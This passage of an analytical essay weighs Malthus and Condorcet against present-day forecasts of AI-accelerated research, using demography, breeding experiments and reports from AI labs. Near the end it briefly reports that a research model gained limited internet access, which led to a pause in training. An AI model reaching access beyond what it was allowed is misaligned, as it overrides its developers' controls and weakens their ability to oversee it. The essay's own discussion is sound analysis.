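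Tadepalli measures research effort by counting staff, while Cunningham and colleagues also include the compute used for experiments and estimate that effort triples each year. Using their figure in his ratio would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.84, and his best estimate would no longer imply an explosion.

Both answers therefore depend heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and the estimates of that rate are poor. Tadepalli pools four estimates. One of them counts only improvements that work at any scale, about 9% a year, and using it alone would reduce his efficiency returns to 0.1. Better data would have to come from the companies.

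### What the companies have measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) comes closest to the task list Tadepalli wanted. The company sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far AI had taken over each. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

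The 26% figure measures who leads the work and is weak evidence of how much faster the work gets done. If that 26% took no time and nothing else had changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably also speeds up much of the remaining 74%, which the figure doesn't count.

It does offer a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate of 3.45. At his rates, including growth in compute, the work that only people can do should shrink by about 72% in six months. The share of Anthropic's work that Claude did not lead shrank by about 25%. The two figures need not match, because companies take time to hand over work that AI can already do, but the gap is a reason to suspect that the estimate is too high.

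OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, measures how often the company's agents completed research tasks that staff gave them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

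The trend is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The 46% figure understates progress if they give agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at. It also doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's research consists of the kind of task they hand over, or how long people spend checking the results.

The same report says that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company spends sensibly, an input's share of the research budget shows how much research effort would rise with more of that input. They had almost no data on what laboratories spend on AI labour and assumed its share was still small. At these prices the share may not be small, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than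 its list prices.

Google DeepMind is the only company to have reported on the pace of progress itself. In October it said it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organisational investment.

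This is better evidence about acceleration than any count of code or completed tasks. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't mean their research was eight times as fast. AI may still be contributing even if the pace of progress is steady. If discoveries are getting harder, progress might have slowed without AI, just as the number of transistors would have grown more slowly if chip companies hadn't kept hiring.

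This also makes it easier to reconcile the October report with Koray Kavukcuoglu's remark in November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. AI can be responsible for a large part of the gains without making them come faster. He may also have been thinking of newer models, since Google released several that autumn. But he gave no figure for the contribution, so his remark is much weaker evidence about the pace of progress than the steady index his laboratory reported in October.

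## Can improvement be projected when its limit is unknown?

Any forecast that extends the present pace of progress will be wrong once progress reaches a limit. Most people in both debates admit that a limit may exist and that they don't know where it is. In the ninth chapter of his *Essay*, Malthus discussed what anyone can conclude from not knowing where the limit is.

### The sheep and the carnation

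Condorcet suggested that human life might keep getting longer. Malthus took him to argue that because nobody can say how long life could become, it can lengthen forever. Malthus called this a "sandy foundation" and insisted that progress with an undefined limit is very different from unlimited progress, since a limit may exist even if nobody can find it.

Malthus's first example was the Leicestershire sheep, which breeders wanted to have small heads and small legs. They believed they could breed as finely as they pleased, because some lambs always have more of the desired quality than their parents. If so, Malthus argued, they could continue until the heads and legs had practically vanished. Since that is absurd, there must be a limit. He couldn't say where it was, but he could name a size beyond it. However long the breeding went on, the sheep would never have heads as small as a rat's.

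Malthus made the same argument about flowers. Gardeners had made carnations much larger, and he thought it presumptuous to claim to have seen the finest one that could ever grow. But he was certain that no carnation would reach the size of a large cabbage.

Malthus considered the objection that flowers are a special case, because a huge carnation would fall under its own weight. He replied that people know this only from experience of how weak carnation stalks are. They also know from experience, without understanding the cause, that human beings are mortal.

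Malthus also concluded that the breeders' maxim must be false, which doesn't follow. Suppose the heads start at a size of 100, and each generation closes half of the remaining gap to 60. They shrink to 80, then 70, then 65. Every generation has lambs with smaller heads than their parents, as the breeders said, but no head is ever smaller than 60. The breed can therefore keep improving forever without its heads becoming as small as a rat's.

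### Whether Malthus answers Condorcet

Condorcet was more careful than Malthus's summary suggests. He wrote that "certainly man will not become immortal," but thought people were "bound to believe" that the average length of life would increase forever unless some physical upheaval of the world prevented it. He admitted that he didn't know which of his two senses of "indefinite" applied, so he did not conclude from his ignorance that there was no limit. Malthus reported the two senses but omitted this admission.

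An increase can continue forever and still have a bound, so the sheep example doesn't refute Condorcet's claim that the increase will never stop. It refutes only the claim that the increase has no bound, which Condorcet did not make.

Malthus had a better argument, that human lifespan had not begun to increase. Lifespans varied with climate, food and habits, but he saw no lasting advance since the earliest records. He rejected the reply that the world is still too young to show one. If people may predict a change in nature without any sign of it, he argued, they may as well predict that the moon will hit the earth tomorrow, and that would put an end to science.

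Condorcet had opened his own chapter with much the same principle, that the natural sciences rest on the constancy of nature's laws. Both men thought forecasts should rest on experience, but they used different evidence. Condorcet looked at the progress of medicine and at the breeding of domestic animals, which suggested to him that parents might pass on improved faculties, while Malthus looked at the length of human life itself.

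Malthus conceded that selective breeding might make people bigger, stronger and perhaps longer-lived, but he doubted that anyone would attempt it, since it would mean "condemning all the bad specimens to celibacy". He said he would change his mind about mortality if there were clear proof that the human race had made, and was still making, definite progress toward an unlimited length of life.

### Average and maximum length of life

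To judge whether such proof has appeared, we need to separate two quantities that Condorcet and Malthus tended to mix. Life expectancy at birth is the average age at which a group of newborns will die. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age anyone reaches. If four people in ten die at the age of one and the other six at 60, life expectancy is about 36. If doctors save the children and everyone dies at 60, life expectancy rises to 60, but the maximum is still 60.

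Average life expectancy has risen greatly. Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits* puts it at around 25 years for early humans, though the evidence is fragmentary, and at around 50 in the most advantaged countries by 1900. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) tracked the highest national life expectancy in each year and found that it had risen by three months a year for 160 years, a total of 40 years.

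Malthus's rule that a forecast needs signs in past experience has a serious problem. By his own account, thousands of years of evidence showed no lasting advance, yet the great rise began within about half a century of his essay. His rule would have excluded the correct prediction along with many foolish ones.

He did much better on the maximum lifespan. *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts* (2023) gives the longest recorded life as 122 years, a record that has stood since 1997. It also says that the ancient Romans officially put the maximum at 100 or 110, and takes such figures as a strong sign that the limit has risen. They are weak evidence, because the Roman figure was an estimate rather than a record, and a much larger population with better documents would produce an older record-holder even if the limit had not changed.

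However, nobody has found a fixed limit near 122. *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* (2021) found no rapid rise in the risk of death beyond that age in any population studied, though earlier studies had blamed the apparent levelling-off on bad data. If the risk does level off at one half per year, about one in 1,000 people who reach 110 will reach 120, and each doubling in the number of 110-year-olds will add roughly one year to the expected record. Lifespan would then have no limit, and would be "indefinite" in Condorcet's strictest sense. But raising the record from 122 to 150 would take 28 doublings, or about 270 million times as many people aged 110.

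### Ceilings that people passed

Experts have often tried to estimate the maximum average life expectancy. In 1990 the American demographer S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues concluded that people aged 50 should not expect more than 35 further years, on average, without a breakthrough in controlling ageing itself. Japanese women passed that figure in 1996. Oeppen and Vaupel listed the ceilings that experts had published between 1928 and 1990, and found that life expectancy had exceeded them an average of five years after publication. Some later ceilings had not been exceeded by 2002.

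The Japanese case leaves out everyone who died before 50, so a fall in child deaths can't explain the gain. Older people must have been living longer too.

The demographers Jacques Vallin and France Meslé replied to Oeppen and Vaupel that their straight line was a series of segments, each produced by a different change in health, as *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy and in Child, Adult and Senior Survival Slowing?* (2015) recounts. In that case, the line would continue only if another change of the same size arrived whenever the last one ran out. Condorcet had made a similar assumption about new methods of thought.

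### Why the gains have slowed

In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues returned to the question with figures for 1990 to 2019 from the countries where people live longest. Average life expectancy was still rising, but more slowly than before, and the maximum had not risen, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). The researchers thought it likely that no more than 15% of women and 5% of men would live to 100 unless medicine can substantially slow ageing, as sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* reports.

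Olshansky told TIME (2024) that in 1990 his group had predicted the slowdown for the early twenty-first century, "as the ability to manufacture time begins to wane". The group's numerical ceiling failed within six years, but its forecast of slower growth has held up well. The forecast had a mechanism behind it. Preventing a death in infancy adds perhaps 80 years to a life, while preventing one at 85 adds only a few, so the largest source of gains is gone once nearly all children survive.

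The best evidence for this mechanism comes from Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), who studied life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For those born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, with no group reaching an average of 100.

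More than half of the slowdown came from smaller gains in survival before the age of five. In Switzerland, falling mortality at those ages added 0.24 years to life expectancy per birth year in the earlier period and 0.07 in the later one. This part of the slowdown was observed, not forecast, since everyone in the study had already passed that age.

The rest depends on forecasting methods that have sometimes been too pessimistic. Andrade and colleagues tested five of them on people born between 1919 and 1938, most of whom had already died, and some of the predicted lifespans were too short. Errors as large as those of the least accurate method could account for 79% of the later gap between the forecast and the old trend in the leading country, but with the most accurate method the figure was only 13%. Even when the researchers doubled the predicted decline in death rates, the Swiss gain rose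 only from 0.20 to 0.32 years, still below the 0.52 years of the earlier period.

Growth in the average can also slow for reasons unrelated to a limit. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compared 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. The table shows how many days life expectancy gained each year in the tenth of regions where it was highest and the tenth where it was lowest.

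| Period | Men, leading regions | Men, trailing regions | Women, leading regions | Women, trailing regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 90 | 129 | 60 | 94 |
| 2000–2009 | 97 | 106 | 66 | 75 |
| 2010–2019 | 77 | 59 | 44 | 39 |

In the trailing regions, annual gains in life expectancy fell by more than half while life expectancy was still well below a level that other Europeans had reached, so a biological ceiling can't have caused the slowdown. Bonnet and colleagues link much of it to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74. They consider progress in the leading regions remarkably stable, which is a little generous, since women's gains there fell by about a quarter between the first period and the last.

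### Maize and chickens

Malthus used breeding as his example, and breeders have since tested it far more thoroughly than he could. At the end of the nineteenth century, researchers at the University of Illinois began breeding separate lines of maize by saving seed from the plants with the most or least oil in their kernels, and likewise for protein. The experiment has run for more than 100 generations.

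The oil content of the high-oil plants rose far above the range of the original field and was still responding to selection after 100 generations. The oiliest plant in the first field would have been a very poor guide to the limit. The low-oil plants eventually had so little oil that selection could hardly reduce it further. Oil content cannot fall below zero, so the limit in that direction was known from the start.

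Broilers, chickens raised for meat, show a similar result over a shorter time. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues compared a modern commercial breed with birds from older lines that researchers had kept without further selection for growth. All the birds ate the same feed, and the modern ones were several times as heavy at the same age, so the difference came from breeding.

Both results are consistent with Malthus's argument. He had said that breeders could make clear progress and that nobody had seen the largest ear of wheat that could ever grow. Chickens are now several times heavier than their ancestors but still far smaller than cows. But his principle would not have helped a farmer in the 1950s decide whether to continue selection for another 20 years, which turned out to be worthwhile.

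### Loose bounds and tight ones

These cases suggest that a bound is reliable for one of two reasons: it is very far away, or somebody knows what causes it.

| Claimed bound | Distance at the time | Basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sheep will have a head as small as a rat's | Very far | General experience | Held |
| People aged 50 will average at most 35 more years | Near | Judgement of which death rates were plausible | Broken within six years |
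| Maize cannot contain less than no oil | Near | Arithmetic | Held |
| Child deaths cannot fall below zero | Near | Arithmetic | Held, and gains slowed |

These are only a few cases, and Oeppen and Vaupel were looking for failures. Still, tight bounds without a known cause are likely to fail, because the expert who sets them has to imagine every way people might improve on the present and will miss the ones nobody has invented yet.

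Knowing what causes a limit is not always enough to project where improvement will stop, because people may be able to remove the cause. Malthus gave the example of telescopes. Their first improvers probably expected larger instruments to keep showing more, but experience had taught astronomers that a very large telescope had a small field and too little light, and magnified the disturbances of the atmosphere. He was right about the atmosphere, and astronomers eventually put telescopes in orbit above it. A weak stalk, like the carnation's, is the same kind of obstacle, and Borlaug and his colleagues bred it out of wheat.

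Other causes can't be removed. Malthus observed that a watch and a perpetual motion machine would equally astonish someone who had seen neither, yet watches were familiar and every attempt to build a perpetual motion machine had failed. Physicists later explained that these attempts failed because such a machine would have to create energy from nothing. The most useful question about a proposed ceiling is therefore whether its cause can be removed, as with the carnation's stalk, or can't, as with the conservation of energy.

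### Ceilings inside AI software

Some limits on AI improvement are clear. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small routine that carries out a calculation on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, no amount of human or AI labour can more than double its speed. If that kernel takes up 40% of a training run, perfecting it shortens the run by 20%.

But this ceiling applies only to this routine. A different algorithm might need far fewer calculations to produce an equally good model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. A forecaster could treat AI as Andrade and colleagues treated mortality, by splitting recent progress into its sources and asking how much more improvement each could provide. If most recent gains had come from routines that are now near full efficiency, a slowdown would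 be likely even if nobody knew the final limit of AI software.

A self-improving program can also exhaust the improvements its techniques can produce. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a program that makes other programs faster and then works on its own code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and soon nothing, because it applies the same techniques every time. A laboratory can invent new techniques, so its progress need not stall in this way, but it would if its AI researchers could only repeat existing techniques.

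Yampolskiy also argues that the speed of light and the supply of matter must eventually restrict any computer, though he concedes that we are obviously far from running out of matter. Like Malthus's claim that sheep can never be bred with heads as small as a rat's, this bound is safe but does little to show where improvement will stop. According to a bolder argument in the same paper, intelligence is like energy, and a machine cannot produce more of it for the same reason that perpetual motion is impossible. But the argument doesn't show that any such law applies to intelligence. Nobody has found a conservation law for it, and companies regularly use their existing models to help make more capable ones.

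### When the test runs out

Progress can also seem to slow because the test used to measure it has a maximum score. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that AI research already shows diminishing returns, citing results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Annual gains on MMLU fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

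No model can score more than 100%, however, so gains had to shrink as scores approached it. Suppose one model raises the score from 60% to 76%, and a later one raises it from 88% to 91.6%. The first gain is more than four times as large in points. But the first model eliminates 40% of the remaining errors and the second eliminates 30%, so by that measure progress has slowed only a little. Only 8.4 points then remain, so another 16-point gain is impossible.

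Unlike MMLU, METR's time horizon has no maximum. It tracks the length of the tasks that models can do, and it kept doubling every few months during the years when MMLU gains were smallest. This shows that MMLU is a poor instrument for detecting diminishing returns, though it doesn't prove that research has escaped them, since companies were also adding compute and staff. A very hard test can mislead in the other direction. It may show no progress for years and then a sudden jump, when models that had been improving all along start to get answers right.

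El Louadi also makes an argument closer to Malthus's, that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement in the 60 years since Good's essay. But for most of that time, no AI system could do any AI research, so there was nothing to observe. Malthus had a much longer record of unchanging lifespans, and life expectancy rose anyway once people had sanitation and vaccines. The absence of acceleration becomes informative only when AI does a substantial share of the research, so the years since 2025 are far more relevant than the previous 60.

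### How far software might go

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the distance to the limit directly in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), because their simulations of accelerating progress have to stop somewhere. They interviewed various people about how software might become more efficient than the human brain and how large each gain might be, then asked others to review the results. One reviewer suggested that there might be further fundamental improvements that nobody had listed, so Davidson and Houlden made an allowance for those.

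The brain is a sensible place to start because it shows that physics permits a certain amount of intelligence from a certain amount of computation, much as one 122-year-old shows that the human lifespan can exceed 115 years. But it doesn't show that programmers can achieve the same on silicon chips.

The estimates beyond the brain are informed guesses, and the paper itself calls them especially speculative. When a reader objected that the range was too narrow, one of its authors agreed that it would be fair to use a much wider one, which would give more probability to "really dramatic intelligence explosions". The history of life expectancy supports the wider range, because experts were so often wrong about what was plausible. But a range that widens in both directions also gives more probability to an early stop. Olshansky's group set its ceiling on life expectancy too low, while anyone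 who extended the old trend to predict an average lifespan of 100 for people born in 1980 was probably too optimistic.

Uncertainty about the limit matters more if progress accelerates. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, where the first doubling takes a year, a limit at ten doublings would end the process after 5.8 years and a limit at 30 would end it after 7.6, if the pattern held right up to the limit. The two cases would look the same for the first 5.8 years, and less than two years would separate a thousandfold gain from a billionfold one. If every doubling took a year, the gap would be 20 years.

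## Does behaviour stay fixed? Birth rates then, decisions about AI now

Malthus was more wrong about births than about food. He wrote in 1798 that if every man could count on a comfortable living for a family, "almost every man would have one". He thought the pressure on food would last forever without a decisive change in "the physical constitution of our nature".

No such change has taken place. The passion between the sexes is presumably about as strong as it was in 1798, as Malthus postulated. But he also assumed that passion would keep producing children at much the same rate whenever parents could feed them, and couples can prevent that without any change in their bodies.

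### French villages before the Revolution

French couples had started having fewer children before Malthus was born. *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* (Blanc, 2023) used online family trees covering millions of people to date the fall in French births to about 1760, more than a century before any other country's. The main method was probably withdrawal, which costs nothing. In 1778 the French writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that "fatal secrets unknown to any animal but man" had reached the countryside.

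Blanc attributes the fall in French birth rates to the Catholic Church's weakening hold. In 1791 the revolutionary government required priests to swear allegiance to it, and Blanc treats a large number of refusals as a sign that a district was still religious. After 1760 people born in such districts had more children than people born elsewhere, but before 1760 there was no difference. The difference also persisted among families who moved, which makes local land or laws a less likely cause. A measure from 1791 is an imperfect guide to what people believed thirty years earlier. But neither mass schooling nor better child survival can have started the fall, because at the time literacy in France was half that of England and Wales, and about half of French children died before the age of five.

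Malthus knew that people could prevent births. He thought Condorcet was recommending either "promiscuous concubinage" or "something else as unnatural", and objected that this would destroy the virtue reformers wanted to promote. This moral objection gives no reason to expect that people would refuse to prevent births in these ways.

### Why births fell elsewhere

In 1973 the demographer Ansley Coale named three conditions for a lasting fall in births. Couples must see family size as something they can choose, expect to gain from having fewer children, and know a method that works. *Forecasting Africa's fertility decline by female education groups* points out that the usual explanations for such a fall often concern different conditions, so several can be true at once.

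Lower child mortality is the simplest explanation for falling birth rates. If couples want four grown children and a third of all children die, they need six births. If every child survives, they need only four, but the next generation is just as large as before. *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition* (Vogl, 2026) concludes from the accumulated research that falling child mortality had roughly this effect, reducing births but not the number of surviving children. Lower mortality can therefore explain a fall from six births to four, but not from four to two. In Sweden, which has the world's oldest national birth and death statistics, death rates fell throughout the nineteenth century, but birth rates fell only near the end of it.

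Schooling gives parents a reason to want fewer children, because they can spend more on each. It also gives women better alternatives to early marriage. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since small families can also afford more schooling. *Education rather than age structure brings demographic dividend* cites studies of Prussia and Ireland in which more schooling led to smaller families and smaller families led to more schooling. Nigeria offers a cleaner test, because its government expanded free primary schooling in the 1970s much faster in some states than in others. Una Osili and Bridget Long (2008), in *Does Female Schooling Reduce Fertility?*, estimated that each extra year at school reduced a woman's births before the age of 25 by about a quarter of a child, though some of those women may only have postponed having children.

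When women can earn more, time spent raising children costs a family more in lost wages. In *Changing World Prices, Women's Wages, and the Fertility Transition*, T. Paul Schultz (1985) tested whether this reduces births. Women did most of the dairy work in Sweden, so when the world price of butter rose relative to grain, their wages rose relative to men's for reasons unrelated to how many children Swedes wanted. Schultz attributed about a quarter of the fall in Swedish births between 1860 and 1910 to this rise in women's relative wages.

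Contraception has mattered less than people often suppose. France's birth rate fell without modern methods, and Vogl concludes that access alone did not reduce births across whole populations, though programmes that also persuaded people may have done more. In the Matlab area of Bangladesh, health workers began delivering contraceptives door to door in 1977. Five years later, women in the villages they visited were having about 15% fewer children than women in comparison villages, according to Shareen Joshi and Schultz (2007) in *Family Planning as an Investment in Development*.

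Ideas about family size also spread. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2019) found that societies closer to the French in language and culture faced lower barriers to adopting birth control. Vogl accepts that new ideas affected when birth rates fell, but thinks they spread after economic changes had made large families less attractive.

None of this fully explains the most recent falls in birth rates. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick studied 236 countries since 1950 and found that births have lately fallen most in poor and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They think none of the common explanations accounts for this and suggest "modernity itself", which makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap, but that is closer to a label than an explanation. Still,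 nobody in this literature thinks hunger now keeps families small.

### Condorcet's forecast of smaller families

Condorcet, in *Future Progress of Man*, predicted that people would choose how many children to have once superstition stopped giving morality "a harshness that corrupts and degrades". If Blanc is right about France, Condorcet correctly predicted both the change and its cause.

Condorcet expected births to fall only in the remote future, but they began to fall in France when he was a teenager. He also expected duty to be the motive, whereas the evidence from Sweden and Nigeria points to more private considerations, such as wages and schooling. In the same chapter, he argued for equal rights and better instruction for women, but he didn't connect either with the number of births.

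He also gave no reason why population should settle at the level the food supply allowed. Couples who stop at one child for their own reasons have no cause to consider whether the population is shrinking.

### From too many people to too few

Women had more than five children on average in the 1960s, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the current figure at 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to keep its size in the long run, and more than half of all countries are below that. The United Nations expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It gives an 80% chance of a peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

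Most of the remaining population growth will come from the large number of young people already alive. Births can stay above deaths for decades after families become small, as they did in China.

The population peak may come sooner. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think the world probably fell below replacement in 2026, and that they put the peak at 2056. They point out that small changes in behaviour have large effects because children come in whole numbers. If every second woman has one fewer child, the average falls from 1.8 to 1.3.

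In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones considered the opposite of Malthus's worry, a population that shrinks for ever. In most models of growth, new ideas come from people, whose number is assumed to be constant or rising. If population instead shrinks by 1% a year, all future researchers together will do only as much work as today's number would do in a century, and that finite amount of research will produce a finite gain.

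In the research equation used earlier for AI, with people supplying the effort, knowledge *A* never rises above

*A*₀ × [1 + *βg*/(*λη*)]^(1/*β*),

where *A*₀ is its present level, *g* its present growth rate and *η* the rate at which the number of researchers shrinks. The table uses the earlier figures for the American economy, with *g* at 1.5%, *β* at 3.4 and *λ* at 1. It assumes that researchers remain a fixed share of the population and sets *A*₀ at 1.

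| Years from now | Knowledge, constant population | Knowledge, population shrinking 1% a year | Share of population left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.45 | 1.38 | 61% |
| 100 | 1.70 | 1.53 | 37% |
| 200 | 2.04 | 1.64 | 14% |
| 500 | 2.62 | 1.70 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.20 | 1.70 | 0.005% |

Improvement is slow but unbounded with a constant population, whereas with a shrinking one it approaches 1.7 and never passes it, which is "indefinite" only in Condorcet's weaker sense. Jones called this second outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stop rising while humanity gradually disappears. It doesn't require extremely small families. By Vogl's approximation, a population's long-run growth rate is ln(births per woman ÷ 2.1) divided by the length of a generation. With 29-year generations, about 1.6 births per woman would produce a 1% annual decline.

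Some evidence suggests that shortages of young workers encourage invention. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) found more labour-saving patents and faster productivity growth in places with lower birth rates. This is reassuring about the next few decades, but it's a weaker reply to Jones, because one ageing country can use ideas from elsewhere, while his argument concerns the whole world's supply of ideas.

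Jones's bleak result also depends on birth rates staying low, much as Malthus's depended on their staying high. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that where women's lifetime births have fallen to low levels, they have not recovered. This is the best evidence available, but it covers only a few generations, and Malthus had a much longer record to support his assumption. AI systems that do research might also make up for the smaller population, a possibility Jones raised.

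### Copies that earn only their running cost

Software can multiply without sexual desire or parents. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them on computers as emulations, or "ems". An em can do whatever mental work the original person could, and its owner can copy it almost instantly. Hanson argued that wages would then fall to about the cost of running one more copy. The same reasoning applies to any AI that can do a worker's job.

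Suppose a copy costs $2 an hour to run and earns $20. Anyone who makes another copy gains $18 an hour, so owners keep copying. As more copies do the same work, each adds less, and the wage falls. Suppose also that the wage halves whenever the number of copies quadruples, because land, machines and everything else they work with stay fixed. In the last row of the table, better chips have reduced the running cost to $1.

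| Copies (millions) | Hourly wage | Running cost | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $2 | 1 |
| 4 | $10 | $2 | 2 |
| 25 | $4 | $2 | 5 |
| 100 | $2 | $2 | 10 |
| 400 | $1 | $1 | 20 |

Owners stop making copies when the wage falls to $2, because another copy would not earn back its running cost. The better chips don't make each copy richer, because owners make more copies until the wage falls to $1. This is Malthus's account of wages, with owners in place of parents. If chips are scarce, competition for them instead pushes the running cost up toward the wage, and chip owners collect the difference.

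But output rises twentyfold in the table. Hanson's conclusion is about what each worker earns, and it doesn't imply that improvement stops. He expected the em economy to double about every month, far faster than any economy in history. Extra copies can do research, so they may speed up discovery, as the growing but poor population does in Kremer's model. Someone who accepts all of Hanson's argument can still expect a software intelligence explosion.

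Low wages could be bad for the copies only if the copies have experiences. Hanson thought many ems would find life worth living, since virtual comforts cost little and software doesn't go hungry. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom feared that competition might favour minds that work efficiently but enjoy nothing, leaving a rich civilisation with nobody to benefit from it, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Humans could not live on $2 an hour in most rich countries, so they would need income from property or the state, or work that copies could not do.

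People escaped Malthus's trap by having smaller families, but restraint by most owners would not prevent Hanson's. Suppose the owners of 99% of all copies stop copying, and the rest double their copies every month. After seven months, the 1% will have grown to 128% of the original total, more than all the others together, provided there are enough chips to run them. A human group that doubled every 25 years would take 175 years to grow as much. An owner who holds back also loses business to those who don't. Wages would therefore stay above the cost of running a copy only if a rule bound nearly all owners, or if chips were in short supply.

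### Cancelled projects and paused training

Restraint can also slow AI progress, and there was some in 2026. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of the year because of local opposition, and $85 billion worth over three years, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the same quarter, but it includes projects that opponents only delayed. The same group counted 45 blocked or delayed projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that cancellations doubled in the third quarter and that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment stopped.

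These counts don't form a steady trend, since delays and cancellations are different. But the opposition has spread well beyond a few towns. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, including proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of adopting one.

OpenAI has also stopped some of its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), this training now runs with no live internet connection.

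A pause sets a laboratory back further when progress is faster. The September pause lasted eleven days. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, that is about 3% of progress, a loss a laboratory can easily absorb. In Forethought's fast example, where the fourth doubling takes less than eight days, the same pause could leave a laboratory more than a doubling behind its rivals.

Investment pushes the other way, and on a much larger scale. By late October five American technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The $130 billion of blocked and delayed projects is about 4% of that total, though the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Governments compete too. In November President Trump accepted the idea of guardrails on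 AI, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.

The history of birth rates suggests that restraint may depend on who benefits from it. A French couple who stopped at two children gained from it whatever their neighbours did. A laboratory that pauses bears all the losses from pausing, while much of the gain in safety goes to everyone, including rivals who carry on. It is more like the parents in Godwin's equal society, who could have large families and rely on others to help support them. People who live near a proposed data centre are closer to the French couple, because if they stop it they avoid the noise and the new power lines, even if the developer builds elsewhere. Local opposition may therefore last longer than voluntary pauses, but it will do less to slow the industry as long as developers can find another site.

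### What each side holds constant

The case for acceleration depends on laboratories using better algorithms to do more research, but they might sell some of the extra capacity to customers. If research effort rises by only 50% with each doubling of efficiency, *r* has to exceed about 1.7 rather than 1. Tadepalli's best estimate of *r* for efficiency was 1.07, so selling that much of the capacity would by itself prevent an explosion in his model. A company could also move chips from customers to research, which would speed up progress until there were no more chips to move.

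Forecasts of what AI will be able to do leave out this kind of choice. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help. Even if such a system existed, its owner or a regulator might still require people to approve each step. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political barriers could stop acceleration "in its tracks" even if it is technically possible, but their equations don't include the decision to automate, which they list as future work.

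Sceptics also assume that some behaviour will stay fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to take decades to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous, but hospitals and regulators set many of those delays themselves and could shorten them if rivals were getting ahead. The share of research that needs people is also partly a choice, because a company can decide to trust a model's judgement before it has good evidence that the judgement is reliable. Even algorithms' dependence on ever more compute may reflect what laboratories chose to look for while chips were plentiful.

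Some of the constants are fixed. No vote or budget can change the speed of light, and a board can't make a three-month training run finish tomorrow. But within days, managers can change the share of chips that goes to research.

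## Does progress in knowledge bring other progress with it?

Faster research would matter much less if it improved only research. Condorcet thought this could not happen with human knowledge. In *Outlines of an historical view of the progress of the human mind*, the 1796 translation of his *Sketch*, he wrote that nature has joined truth, happiness and virtue "by a chain which cannot be broken". If he was right, showing that knowledge will keep growing also shows that people will become happier and better.

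### The links in the chain

The link from truth to happiness is easier to follow. Science improves tools, farming and medicine, so people live more comfortably and work less. Condorcet also thought that different kinds of equality reinforce each other. More equal instruction makes people more equally able to earn, which makes their fortunes more equal, and more families can then afford instruction.

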